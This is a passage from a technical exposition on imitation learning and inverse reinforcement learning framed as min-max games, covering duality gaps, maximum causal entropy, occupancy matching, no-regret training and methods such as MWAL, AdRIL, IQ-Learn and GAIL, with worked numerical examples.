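which is smallest where 4p³ = 1, at p ≈ 0.63. The distance there is about 0.166. If the reward player goes first with weights (w₁, w₂), the learner can answer with p = 0 for a payoff of (w₁ + w₂)/2, or with p = 1 for a payoff of −(w₁ + w₂)/2. One of these is at most zero, so the max-min value is 0 and the duality gap is about 0.166.

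The choice p = 0.63 is also unstable. The reward player's best response to it is roughly the weights (−0.78, 0.62), which give the learner a return of −0.78p + 0.62p². That return is lowest at p = 0.63, so the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall is the worst response to this reward, and the learner would do better to switch to p = 0. Under these weights, the payoff rises and then falls as p goes from 0 to 1, a shape that the conditions of Sion's theorem rule out.

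The same difficulty arises in any task with more than one step. The probability of a trajectory is a product of action probabilities, one for each step, so the return contains products of the policy's parameters. A payoff that is convex under a reward f is concave under −f, so if the reward class contains the negative of every reward, the payoff can be convex under all of them only if it is linear. Kamoutsi and colleagues describe the problem over policies as nonconvex and nonconcave for this reason, and make it linear in each variable separately by using occupancy measures instead of policies.

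There are three standard ways to make the return linear, and all three can represent the expert in this example.

- **Mixed policies.** The return is linear in the probabilities of the policies in the mixture. The expert puts 1/2 on "always A" and 1/2 on "never A".
- **Occupancy measures.** The return is linear in ρ. The expert's ρ belongs to an ordinary policy that picks the first action by a coin toss and then repeats it, which requires reading the record of the first action.
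- **Causally conditioned action distributions.** For each sequence of states, these give the probability of each sequence of actions, with every action depending only on what has happened so far: P(a₁…a_T ‖ s₁…s_T) = Πₜ π(aₜ | s₁…sₜ, a₁…aₜ₋₁).

The last of these treats the whole product of action probabilities as a single variable. A trajectory's probability is this variable times the transition probabilities, which are constants, so the return is a weighted sum of such variables. The two-step example has four, for the sequences AA, AB, BA and BB. The expert has (1/2, 0, 0, 1/2), while the learner can reach only points on the curve (p², p(1−p), p(1−p), (1−p)²). The valid tables of these variables form the causal polytope. Swamy and colleagues name both this polytope and the weights of a mixed policy as representations for which the order of min and max does not matter.

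### A reward can have too many best responses

When the gap is zero, any optimal reward from the max-min problem and any optimal policy from the min-max problem are best responses to each other. *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* (2018) lists this interchangeability as a standard property of finite zero-sum games, along with the facts that all equilibria have the same payoff and that there is either one equilibrium or infinitely many. Kamoutsi and colleagues add that if the expert is optimal for the true reward, and that reward belongs to the reward class, then the expert and the true reward are part of a saddle point.

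Inverse reinforcement learning followed by ordinary reinforcement learning does not necessarily produce the equilibrium policy. The equilibrium policy is a best response to the optimal reward, but other best responses may do much worse in the game. In the one-state example the optimal reward is zero, so every policy is a best response to it, including "always +1", which can trail the expert by 1. Jarboui and Perchet (2021), in *A Generalised Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework*, cite the same ambiguity as the reason the basic inverse problem is ill-posed, since every policy is optimal under a constant cost.

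An optimal reward can also fail to determine the equilibrium policy when the reward is not constant. In the car example for MWAL, the slow right-lane policy and the fast policy are equally good under the optimal weights, so a planner may return either. Each does worse than the expert on one feature. The equilibrium mixture does better than the expert on both, but its mixing probabilities can't be recovered from the reward alone.

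### Maximum causal entropy

Ziebart's maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning removes the ambiguity. The causal entropy of a policy is

H(π) = E_π[ −Σₜ γᵗ log π(aₜ|sₜ) ],

the discounted total of the randomness in its actions. If we subtract H(π) from the payoff, the policy player gains by being random wherever the reward leaves it indifferent. Ho and Ermon prove that this entropy, written as a function of the occupancy measure, is strictly concave:

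H̄(ρ) = −Σ ρ(s,a) log( ρ(s,a) / Σₐ′ ρ(s,a′) ), with the outer sum over all s and a.

The new payoff is therefore strictly convex in ρ, and a strictly convex function has at most one minimiser. Each reward now has exactly one best response. In the one-state example, the best response to the zero reward is to mix evenly, as the expert does.

Ziebart arrived at this entropy from a different problem. Many policies can match the expert's feature expectations, and he proposed choosing the one with the highest causal entropy:

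maximise H(π) subject to μ(π) = μ(π_E).

Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention a justification that is itself a game. If an adversary may choose the true distribution from all those consistent with the data, the maximum-entropy distribution has the smallest expected log loss. They then derive the algorithm by putting a multiplier on each matching constraint. The vector θ of multipliers turns out to be a set of reward weights, and the algorithm alternates between the two players:

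1. Start with any weights θ.
2. Compute the policy's best response by working backwards from the end of the task:
   - Q(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]
   - V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)
   - π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))
3. Compute μ(π).
4. Move the weights towards the features on which the learner falls short, θ ← θ + α(μ(π_E) − μ(π)), and return to step 2 until the two vectors agree.

Step 2 is ordinary planning with the maximum over actions replaced by a soft maximum. If two actions have Q values of 2 and 1, the ordinary maximum is 2 and the better action gets all the probability. The soft maximum is 2.31, and the better action gets a probability of 0.73 and the other 0.27.

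The derivation uses the standard method for convex problems, although Gleave and Toyer acknowledge that the problem is not convex in the action probabilities. *Learner-aware Teaching* (2019) attributes the non-convexity to the feature-expectation term and notes that strong duality, meaning a zero duality gap, still holds. It holds because the entropy is concave and the matching constraints are linear in the occupancy measure ρ.

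For rewards that are linear in the weights, step 4 also follows the gradient of the log-likelihood of the expert's actions. This requires the transitions in the demonstrations to occur at their true frequencies, which a finite sample from a random environment does not guarantee. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that the game and maximum likelihood are equivalent given unlimited data, and also on finite data if the transitions are deterministic. With finite data and random transitions, the two differ by a correction term. The game is still convex in the reward, but the likelihood problem is generally nonconvex, so it is unclear whether it can be solved efficiently.

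### Why the entropy must be causal

The entropy of whole trajectories is the causal entropy plus the entropy of the environment's transitions. A learner that maximised the total would favour actions with unpredictable results. Ziebart's earlier maximum-entropy method used trajectory entropy. This causes no problem if transitions are deterministic, because their entropy is then zero.

With random transitions, extending that method in the obvious way weights each trajectory by its transition probability times the exponential of its return. Gleave and Toyer illustrate the problem with a choice between a long, safe path and a risky shortcut. Suppose the safe path has return 0, and the shortcut has return 5 with probability 0.1 and −100 with probability 0.9. The safe path then has weight 1, the successful shortcut has weight 0.1 × e⁵, or about 14.8, and the failed shortcut has practically none.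 The model therefore gives a successful shortcut a probability of 94%, as if the driver could choose the outcome. In the causal version, the shortcut's Q value is its average return of −89.5, so the policy almost never takes it.

### Inverse reinforcement learning as occupancy matching

With one best response per reward, inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning does lead to the equilibrium policy. This is Proposition 3.2 of Ho and Ermon, restated here with rewards in place of their costs. The inverse step chooses the reward r that maximises

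−ψ(r) + min over π of [ U(π,r) − H(π) ],

where ψ is a convex penalty that discourages some rewards or forbids them altogether. The reinforcement learning step then finds the policy with the highest J_r(π) + H(π). By the proposition, the resulting policy is the one that minimises

ψ*(ρ_E − ρ_π) − H(π), where ψ*(x) = max over r of [ Σ x(s,a)r(s,a) − ψ(r) ].

The function ψ* is the convex conjugate of ψ, and here it measures how far the learner's occupancy measure is from the expert's. The proof has five steps.

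1. Write both problems with one function, L(ρ,r) = Σ (ρ_E − ρ)(s,a) r(s,a) − ψ(r) − H̄(ρ). Maximising over r and then minimising over ρ gives occupancy matching, with some solution ρ_A. The reverse order gives inverse reinforcement learning, with some solution r̃.
2. L is convex in ρ and concave in r, and the valid occupancy measures form a compact, convex set. The two orders therefore have the same value, and (ρ_A, r̃) is a saddle point.
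3. By the definition of a saddle point, ρ_A minimises L(ρ, r̃).
4. Reinforcement learning on r̃ also minimises L(ρ, r̃). Since L is strictly convex in ρ, there is only one minimiser, so both procedures arrive at the same ρ.
5. Each occupancy measure belongs to one policy, so the policies are the same too.

If step 4 had no entropy term, reinforcement learning could stop at a different minimiser, as in the examples with too many best responses.

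Different penalties produce different algorithms. If ψ is zero for rewards in a class F and infinite for all others, then ψ* is the largest mismatch over F, and the result is apprenticeship learning with an entropy bonus. Generative adversarial imitation learning uses a penalty that adapts to the demonstrations. Jarboui and Perchet extend the proposition to objectives that give more weight to later states. They show that the solution is again a Nash equilibrium between a policy and a cost, provided the weights on later steps decay geometrically.

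### A deterministic expert

The simplest penalty is a constant, which treats every reward equally. The reward player can then multiply any mismatch by an arbitrarily large number, so ψ* is infinite unless ρ_π = ρ_E. Ho and Ermon conclude in a corollary that reinforcement learning on an optimal reward r̃ for this problem reproduces the expert's occupancy measure exactly.

The corollary takes for granted that an optimal reward exists. In the one-state example with the entropy bonus, the best response to weight w plays +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2w)). Matching a given expert requires these weights:

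| Expert's probability of playing +1 | Weight needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 2.30 |
| 0.9999 | 4.61 |
| 1 | no finite weight |

For an expert who always plays +1, the reward player's objective is −log(1 + e^(−2w)), which approaches 0 as w grows but never reaches it. The min-max value is also 0, so there is no duality gap, but no reward is optimal, and the corollary is only vacuously true for this expert. The same thing happens in larger tasks when the expert never takes some action. A best response of the form exp(Q − V) gives every action a positive probability as long as the rewards are finite, so the learner can match such an expert only in the limit, as rewards (or costs) grow without bound.

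Convexity makes the two values equal, but guaranteeing that some reward achieves the maximum requires a further condition. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses Slater's condition, which requires a feasible point that satisfies the inequality constraints strictly. *DexDICE* (2026), a method that learns from two experts' recorded data, states the version for linear equations, in which the solutions must include a point in the relative interior of the domain. Here the constraint ρ = ρ_E leaves a single point. If the expert never takes some action in a state that it visits, that point fails the condition because it lies on the boundary, where the slope of the entropy is infinite.

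This also matters when the expert is not deterministic, because any finite set of demonstrations will have states where some actions never occur, and the expert looks deterministic there. Limiting the rewards keeps the problem well behaved, but the learner then matches the expert only approximately. If the expert always plays +1, the learner plays +1 with probability 0.88 when |w| is at most 1, and with probability 0.998 when |w| is at most 3. Reducing the weight on entropy has the same effect as enlarging the reward class.

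Ho and Ermon set the entropy weight to zero in all but one of their experimental tasks, so the uniqueness argument did not apply to most of their runs. Their algorithm depends on that argument less than the two-stage procedure does, because it alternates between updating the policy and the reward and never trains a new policy on a finished reward.

### Policies of limited capacity

The full set of occupancy measures is convex, but a network with parameters θ can produce only some of them. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of this restriction in a closely related problem, where a learner maximises one return while keeping several others above set levels. Each constraint has a multiplier that acts as a reward weight. If some policy satisfies every constraint with a margin, the duality gap over all policies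 is zero because the full set of occupancy measures is convex.

They call a parameterisation ε-universal if every policy π has some π_θ close to it, in the sense that in each state the absolute differences between their action probabilities sum to at most ε. Small errors at each step could in principle pile up over a long task. Their lemma limits the damage. The two occupancy measures, scaled by 1−γ, differ by at most ε/(1−γ) in total. For returns scaled in the same way, the optimum P* over all policies and the value D_θ of the dual problem for the parameterised policies satisfy

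P* ≥ D_θ ≥ P* − (B₀ + ‖λ‖₁B) ε/(1−γ).

B₀ bounds the main reward, B bounds the constrained ones, and λ contains the optimal multipliers for a slightly stricter set of constraints.

This theorem does not carry over directly, because matching an expert exactly leaves no slack, but the lemma gives a similar bound for imitation. Let v be the value of the game over all policies, and let every reward lie between −B and B. Restricting the policy player cannot lower either value, so the max-min value is still at least v. The min-max value is at most v + Bε/(1−γ), because some π_θ is close enough to the optimal policy that its payoff under any reward is at most Bε/(1−γ) higher. Both values therefore lie between v and v + Bε/(1−γ), so the gap is at most Bε/(1−γ). For unscaled returns, we divide this bound by 1−γ again. With γ = 0.9, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound for unscaled returns is then 1, and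 the largest possible return is 10.

Paternain and colleagues tested the effect in a gridworld with two bridges to the goal. The shorter route crossed an unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99% probability. When they solved the policy step exactly with a shortest-path algorithm, the duality gap effectively vanished. When they took a single policy-gradient step per round, the gap shrank more slowly. They then restricted the policy by grouping cells and requiring the same action probabilities throughout each group, much as the learner in the two-step example had to use the same p twice. Coarser groups gave larger gaps, and with very coarse groups the agent could not learn a successful policy.

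A larger network does not necessarily make ε small. The same paper notes that policy networks usually output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance. If the distribution is a bell curve, no choice of mean and variance can put half the probability on each of two well-separated steering angles.

### Games between neural networks

When both players are networks, neither side of the game is convex, and there may be no saddle point. The best-studied case is the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces artificial data and a discriminator is trained to tell it from real data. According to *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (2020), an equilibrium exists if the generator can reproduce the data distribution. The corresponding condition in imitation learning is that the policy class contains the expert.

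If the generator cannot reproduce the data, an equilibrium may or may not exist. The paper proves that there is none in certain one-dimensional games where the discriminator may be any function whose slope never exceeds 1, and that another family of games, with quadratic discriminators, lacks even a local equilibrium. In these games the generator closest to the data is not part of any equilibrium, just as p = 0.63 was not in the two-step example. The paper also gives cases where the generator cannot match the data but the closest one is still part of an equilibrium.

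Letting the players randomise over networks restores the existence of an equilibrium. Glicksberg proved in the early 1950s that a zero-sum game with compact choice sets and a continuous payoff has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, which here are probability distributions over each network's parameters. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) applies this theorem to GANs and treats bounded parameters as a plausible assumption. *DUEL* (2026) applies it to two policies, a Challenger and a Solver, and argues that weight decay and gradient clipping keep their parameters bounded in practice.

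In imitation learning, a distribution over policy networks is a mixed policy. In the two-step example, an even mixture of p = 0 and p = 1 matches the expert exactly, which no single p can do. The payoff is linear in the reward, so a random reward has the same effect as its average. For example, a fair coin toss between w = 1 and w = −1 is equivalent to w = 0.

The mixture can be small if some error is acceptable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, presents the standard result that finite zero-sum games have nearly optimal mixtures over a small number of strategies. MWAL's output is one such mixture. According to the book, a single large enough generator can also simulate such a mixture if it is given an extra random input. A policy would have to keep that input fixed for the whole episode, because redrawing it at every step would bring back the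 independent choices that caused the gap. None of these results guarantees that gradient training will find the equilibrium.

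## How the two players are trained

Gradient training can miss an equilibrium even when each player chooses from a convex set. In the one-state game, m is the learner's feature expectation, w is the reward weight, both lie between −1 and 1, and the payoff is −wm. The equilibrium is m = 0 and w = 0. If both players take a gradient step of size η at the same moment, the updates are

m ← m + ηw and w ← w − ηm.

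The run below starts at m = 0.4 and w = 0, with η = 0.5. Any value that leaves the allowed range is reset to the nearest endpoint.

| Step | m | w | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.000 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.300 | −0.400 | 0.500 |
| 4 | −0.175 | −0.600 | 0.625 |
| 6 | −0.731 | −0.275 | 0.781 |
| 8 | −0.823 | 0.525 | 0.977 |
| 10 | −0.093 | 1.000 | 1.004 |

Until the players hit the limits, each step multiplies their squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + η², so with smaller steps they still spiral outward, but more slowly. From step 10 on, they repeat a loop of 14 steps. The learner's worst shortfall is |m|, which varies between 0.09 and 1 during the loop. If the players take turns instead of moving together, they circle the equilibrium without getting closer.

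The problem is that each player responds only to its opponent's current choice. Paul Christiano describes the same problem in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a blog post on Abbeel and Ng's method.

### Why averages settle down

The second half of the 14-step loop repeats the first half with the signs reversed, so m and w both average exactly 0 over the loop, which is the equilibrium. A mixed policy that picks one of the 14 policies at random would match the expert, although most of the 14 do badly on their own.

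A player can also use the average during training. Suppose the reward player responds to the average of all past policies, and the policy player responds to the current reward with m = 1 or m = −1. Whenever the past values of m add up to more than zero, the reward player penalises m = 1, so the policy player chooses m = −1 next. The sum stays within 1 of zero, so after t rounds the average is within 1/t of the equilibrium.

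A player that best-responds to the plain average of its opponent's past choices can do badly against some opponents. If the payoffs for w in successive rounds are 0.5w, −w, w, −w, …, the choice that would have done best so far flips every round. A player following it loses 1 per round, while w = 0 would have lost nothing. No-regret algorithms avoid this by changing their choice gradually. Christiano describes multiplicative weights, the rule in MWAL, as training against all past strategies equally with a bonus for playing unpredictably.

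### From no regret to equilibrium

The proof that this works takes four lines. Over N rounds, the reward player picks f₁, …, f_N with a no-regret algorithm, and the policy player answers each fᵢ with a best response πᵢ. Let ε be the reward player's average regret, π̄ the mixed policy that picks each πᵢ with probability 1/N, and f̄ the average reward. Then

max over f of U(π̄,f) = max over f of (1/N) Σ U(πᵢ,f)

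≤ (1/N) Σ U(πᵢ,fᵢ) + ε

= (1/N) Σ [min over π of U(π,fᵢ)] + ε

≤ min over π of U(π,f̄) + ε.

The first line is the definition of a mixed policy. The second uses the reward player's low regret, and the third uses the policy player's best responses. The last line holds because a single policy used for all N rewards cannot do better than a separate policy for each.

The first expression is at least the min-max value, and the last is at most the max-min value plus ε. So neither player can gain more than ε by deviating from (π̄, f̄), and the duality gap is at most ε. Since ε shrinks to zero as N grows, the argument also proves the minimax theorem for this game. Zahavy and colleagues give this argument for MWAL and point out that it cannot yield a bound better than order 1/ε² rounds, so halving the error takes four times as many rounds.

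In practice, the planner may miss the best response by up to δ, which adds δ to the bound. Both players may also use no-regret algorithms instead of best responses, in which case the bound includes the sum of their regrets. Taking gradient steps that shrink at a suitable rate is a no-regret algorithm, so the averages of a run like the one above converge even though the run itself does not.

### A slow policy or a slow reward

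Swamy and colleagues, in their 2021 paper on moment matching, call the two ways of assigning the roles primal and dual.

| | Primal | Dual |
|---|---|---|
| Policy player | Changes gradually, with a no-regret algorithm | Solves a reinforcement learning problem almost to the optimum |
| Reward player | Picks the best response to the current policy | Changes gradually, with a no-regret algorithm |
| Policy to return | The best iterate, or the average | The average, or one policy trained with an entropy bonus on the average reward |

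In the primal scheme, a single iterate is good enough. The expert's policy has payoff 0 against every reward, so a no-regret policy player has an average payoff of at most ε, and the payoff must be at most ε in at least one round. Because the reward in that round is a best response to the policy, the payoff is also that policy's worst shortfall. The learner can therefore find the best iterate by comparing the payoffs it has already computed.

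The same selection fails in the dual scheme, where a low payoff means only that πᵢ does well under fᵢ. In the one-state game, both "always +1" and "always −1" pass this test, but neither matches the expert, though an even mixture of them does.

To avoid storing many policies, the dual scheme of Swamy and colleagues subtracts α times the causal entropy from the payoff. At the end, it trains one policy on the average reward with the same entropy bonus. A larger α keeps this policy closer to the equilibrium of the modified game but moves that equilibrium further from the original game's. To guarantee a shortfall of at most δ per step, their bound uses an α proportional to δ and requires solving the modified game to within an error proportional to δ³, so halving δ means cutting that error by a factor of eight.

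Neither argument applies to the last iterate. One remedy is an optimistic update, in which each player extrapolates its opponent's latest move, using 2w − w_previous in place of w and 2m − m_previous in place of m. From the same start and with the same η, ten optimistic steps reduce the distance from 0.4 to 0.098, while ten ordinary steps raise it to 1.004.

### Known algorithms in the two schemes

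MWAL is a dual method because its reward player is the one that updates gradually. Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning is also dual. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) lists MWAL as primal, which does not match the algorithm that Syed and Schapire published.

The projection algorithm also belongs here, because its reward player responds to the mixture of all past policies. Zahavy and colleagues interpret it as a Frank–Wolfe method, in which the reward is the direction that reduces the squared distance to the expert fastest and planning for that reward is the linear step. Plain Frank–Wolfe converges fast when the target lies in the interior of the set of achievable feature expectations, but an expert who is optimal for some reward lies on the boundary. If the learner's feature expectations are estimated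 from simulation, a stochastic version keeps the same rate provided that the number of trajectories per round grows with the square of the round number.

AdRIL (Adversarial Reward-moment Imitation Learning), one of the algorithms in the 2021 paper, is a dual method with a reward that needs no training. The slope of the payoff with respect to the reward of one state-action pair is ρ_E(s,a) − ρ_π(s,a). Adding up these slopes over k rounds and dividing by k gives

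f(s,a) = ρ_E(s,a) − (average of ρ(s,a) over the k past policies).

Suppose the expert goes left half the time and the first policy always goes left. The reward is then −0.5 for left and 0.5 for right. If the next policy always goes right, the average of the two policies matches the expert and both rewards become 0. The entropy bonus then makes the learner choose left and right equally often. In continuous tasks, where exact states never recur, a Gaussian kernel spreads each visit over nearby states and actions.

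An earlier method, soft Q imitation learning (SQIL), fixes the reward at 1 for the expert's data and 0 for the learner's. Swamy and colleagues treat it as a version of AdRIL that loses the guarantee because it never updates its reward. As the learner improves, its expert-like actions enter the data with reward 0, so the reward for good behaviour decays. In tests on simulated control tasks, AdRIL outperformed generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) and did not suffer the collapse in performance that SQIL did.

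AdVIL (Adversarial Value-moment Imitation Learning) is primal and needs no simulator. It replaces the reward with a difference of values, f(s,a) = v(s,a) − E[v(s′,a′)], where a′ is the learner's action in the next state. Along the learner's own trajectories these differences cancel, leaving only the value at the start. The expert starts from the same states, so in a task of T steps the payoff becomes

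U = E_expert[ Σₜ ( v(sₜ,aₜ) − E_{a∼π}[v(sₜ,a)] ) ].

Every state in this formula comes from the demonstrations. Both players take gradient steps, and v has a higher learning rate so that it stays close to a best response. The drawbacks are that v must represent long-run consequences as well as immediate reward, and that the performance guarantee is weaker.

A more literal primal method came from Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016), in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*. For weight vectors of length at most 1, the best reward has a closed form:

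w = (μ(π_E) − μ(π)) / ‖μ(π_E) − μ(π)‖.

The algorithm runs the current policy, computes w, takes one policy-gradient step to raise the return under w·φ, and repeats. This is gradient descent on a single function, the learner's worst shortfall. In the one-state game, steps of 0.1 take m from 0.4 to 0 in four rounds and then keep it within 0.1 of 0. With a neural-network policy, that function is not convex, so the method guarantees only a local minimum.

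Ho and colleagues checked how much this reduces performance on 64 by 64 gridworlds, where Syed and colleagues' linear program finds the global optimum. The gradient method's policies achieved at least 98% of the linear program's performance. On a grid with 65,536 states, the gradient method took about 4 minutes, while the linear program took 10 on average. A second version, which limits how much the policy can change per step, learned much faster on a task with many sensors. In a driving simulator with 610 sensor inputs, the learner imitated human drivers less closely than it had imitated the expert in the gridworlds. The evasive driver averaged 149.5 km/h, while the learner averaged 110.4.

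GAIL and AdVIL fit the primal scheme only approximately, because their reward players take gradient steps instead of computing full best responses.

### The cost of the inner problem

The proofs give the number of rounds needed, but each round of the dual scheme requires solving a whole reinforcement learning problem. Swamy and colleagues illustrate how large this problem can be with a tree in which every action leads to a new state and the expert always takes the rightmost branch. With |A| actions and T steps, there are |A|ᵀ paths. With three actions, there are 59,049 paths after 10 steps and about 3.5 billion after 20.

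Even when the reward player already favours the expert's path, the learner still has to find it. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm must try every path in such a tree to learn that the others have low reward. The primal scheme has the same problem when its no-regret step optimises the policy against the average of all past rewards. Swamy and colleagues (2023) prove that, in the worst case, both schemes need on the order of |A|ᵀ interactions to learn a policy whose return falls short of the expert's by at most half the best possible return.

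The demonstrations already show the expert's path through the tree. If the simulator can place the learner at each of the expert's states, the learner needs to compare only |A| branches at each level, or 60 in total for the 20-step tree. The 2023 paper presents two algorithms based on this idea.

- **Moment Matching by Dynamic Programming (MMDP)** trains a separate policy for each time step, starting with the last. It puts the learner in an expert state, tries a random action, follows the policies it has already trained for the later steps, and solves a small matching game for the current one.
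- **No-Regret Moment Matching (NRMM)** trains one policy for all steps. It picks a random time and an expert state from that time, tries a random action, and follows the current policy to the end.

For finite policy and reward classes, the number of interactions per round grows with T³|A|²/ε², which is polynomial in the task's length T. In exchange, the worst-case imitation gap grows with T², as in behavioural cloning, instead of T.

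Cloning needs no simulator, so the advantage of resets is in easier tasks. In one example, a track has three rows, the expert stays in the middle, and only the bottom row is bad. If the policy for step 2 sometimes slips down a row, the cloned policy still goes straight at step 1, as the expert did. MMDP's simulated runs include the later slips, so its policy moves up a row at step 1 and loses nothing.

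Resets can work with the dual scheme, even though the best policy for the current reward may visit states far from the expert's, because the four-line proof doesn't require a best response. It only requires each πᵢ to do at least as well as the expert under fᵢ. Every payoff in the second line is then at most zero, and the average policy trails the expert by at most ε under any reward in the class.

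A combined method, FILTER (Fast Inverted Loop Training via Expert Resets), starts from an expert state with probability α and from an ordinary start otherwise. Swamy and colleagues tested it on simulated walking tasks with random disturbances, using 25 demonstrations, and on two large mazes. It beat both cloning and a strengthened version of GAIL in four of five environments. In the walking tasks α = 0.5 worked better than α = 1, but α = 1 worked best in the mazes, where exploration is hardest. Little theory covers intermediate values of α, because good performance on a mixture of starting states does not imply good performance on either kind.

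Putting a physical robot into an arbitrary state is often impractical. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposes keeping the learner near the expert's states by making its value estimates pessimistic elsewhere. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) adds the expert's transitions to the data from which the learner estimates values and uses the expert's next action in those estimates. These changes sped up learning on standard simulated tasks, but the paper leaves the theory to future work.

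### Folding two players into one function

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, remove the inner problem by training a single function Q(s,a). With the soft maximum V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a) from maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, this function determines both players' choices:

- the policy, π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))
- the reward, r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)]

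Since this policy is the best response to this reward, the learner's return plus entropy is simply V at the start, and the game reduces to one maximisation:

maximise over Q: E_expert[ r(s,a) − c·r(s,a)² ] − (1−γ) E[V(s₀)],

where the expert average uses the scaled occupancy measure and c sets a penalty on large rewards.

Besides keeping numbers small, the penalty is the only part of the objective that connects an action to the states that follow it. Along the expert's trajectories, the average of V(s) − γV(s′) equals (1−γ)E[V(s₀)]. If c = 0, the objective is therefore the average of Q(s,a) − V(s), which is the log-probability of the expert's actions, and the method becomes behavioural cloning.

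Garg and colleagues prove that, for finite states and actions, an unrestricted Q and a suitable penalty, the objective is concave in Q and the game has a unique saddle point. With continuous actions, V has no simple formula, so they train a separate policy network to approximate the best response, and the method again alternates between two networks. Trained on one demonstration on a simulated humanoid, the method scored 5,227, compared with 5,313 for the expert and 233 for GAIL. The recovered reward depends on the environment's transitions, so it may not carry over to a new environment.

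In continuous tasks, the released implementation applies the penalty to the learner's data as well. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, show that this changes the game, because the penalty now depends on the policy and exp(Q − V) is no longer its best response. The change also explains why training became more stable. With the penalty on expert data alone, the optimal reward is (1 − ρ_π/ρ_E)/(2c), which falls without limit where the expert rarely goes. With equal weight on both kinds of data it is

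r(s,a) = (1/c) (ρ_E(s,a) − ρ_π(s,a)) / (ρ_E(s,a) + ρ_π(s,a)),

which stays between −1/c and 1/c. Training then amounts to fitting Q with a fixed reward of 1/c on expert data and −1/c on the learner's, much as in SQIL.

LS-IQ also corrects the value of states that end an episode, which IQ-Learn sets to zero. If every step has reward −1 and γ = 0.99, continuing forever has a value of −100, so a value of zero makes ending the episode, for example by falling over, look better than continuing. LS-IQ instead gives the end state the value of receiving the fixed reward forever. In a test where the learner had to reach a goal without entering an area that ended the episode, it failed to do so consistently with the original rule and succeeded with the corrected one. In further tests on simulated robots, using fixed value targets for expert data helped considerably, while the additional function that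 restores the correct best response made little difference. The fixed targets bias the solution, and Al-Hafez and colleagues justify them only by intuition and results.

Barde, Roy and colleagues, in *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting* (2020), build the reward player's classifier out of two policies instead. One is the current policy π, which generates trajectories, and the other is a trainable policy π̃. The classifier's probability that a trajectory τ came from the expert is

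D(τ) = Πₜ π̃(aₜ|sₜ) / ( Πₜ π̃(aₜ|sₜ) + Πₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) ).

The transition probabilities cancel, so computing D doesn't require knowing them. If π̃ gives the actions in a two-step trajectory probabilities 0.8 and 0.9, and π gives them 0.5 each, then D = 0.72/0.97, or about 0.74. The best classifier has π̃ equal to the expert's policy on the trajectories the expert produces, whatever π is. Training the classifier therefore yields the next policy without a reinforcement learning step.

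This result assumes that the classifier reaches its optimum and that π̃ can represent the expert. In practice, the algorithm trains for a few passes, copies π̃ into π, collects new trajectories and repeats. Barde and colleagues also use short windows instead of whole trajectories, which assumes that the first state of each window is equally likely under both policies. This assumption is generally false until the learner matches the expert.

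### Convergence with neural networks

Most of these guarantees rely on convexity, which is lost with neural networks. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Neural Networks* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2020) gave the first proof of global convergence for this kind of training with networks. Earlier analyses either showed convergence only to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero but the policy may be poor, or covered only systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs.

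The algorithm updates the reward with gradient ascent and the policy with a natural policy gradient, which scales each step by its effect on the action probabilities. A third network estimates the action values. After N iterations, the learner's largest shortfall under any reward in the class is of order 1/√N.

The result holds for two-layer networks in which training changes only the first layer and keeps its weights within a fixed distance of their random starting values. Under this restriction, wide networks are almost linear in their weights, which restores much of the structure that the convex proofs need. The analysis also assumes that the reward class contains only functions that such a restricted network can produce, and that the set of actions is finite, which excludes robots with continuous controls.

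## Generative adversarial imitation learning

Zhang and colleagues proved convergence for generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a method Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. Before GAIL, the linear reward classes of apprenticeship learning already worked with large policy networks, but they could express only what the designer had listed as features. Ho and Ermon let the reward be any positive function of state and action, and replaced the fixed class with a penalty ψ(r) subtracted from the payoff. With their choice of penalty, the reward player's problem becomes an ordinary classification problem, which neural networks handle well.

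### Three penalties

The policy player then minimises ψ*(ρ_E − ρ_π), minus any entropy bonus, by the earlier result on inverse reinforcement learning and occupancy matching. The convex conjugate ψ* therefore acts as the distance between the two occupancy measures.

A simple driving example has only three state-action pairs: cruising, overtaking and tailgating. The occupancy measures, scaled to sum to 1, are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for the expert and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) for the learner.

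With no penalty, the distance between these two occupancy measures is infinite, as it is between any two that differ. Ho and Ermon regard exact matching as impractical because a finite set of demonstrations leaves out most state-action pairs in a large environment. The learner would have to avoid all of those pairs merely for lack of data.

Apprenticeship learning allows only rewards that are weighted sums of the features, so the distance is the largest mismatch over the allowed weights. If the only feature in the example marks overtaking, the mismatch is zero because both drivers overtake 30% of the time, and the learner can keep tailgating half the time. Ho and Ermon explain that such failures occur because the method has to encode the expert as one of the allowed rewards. If none of these rewards explains the expert's behaviour well, a policy trained on that encoding will not imitate the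 expert.

The GAIL penalty, rewritten for rewards instead of costs, is

ψ(r) = Σ ρ_E(s,a) [ r(s,a) − log(1 − e^(−r(s,a))) ] if every r(s,a) is positive, and infinity otherwise.

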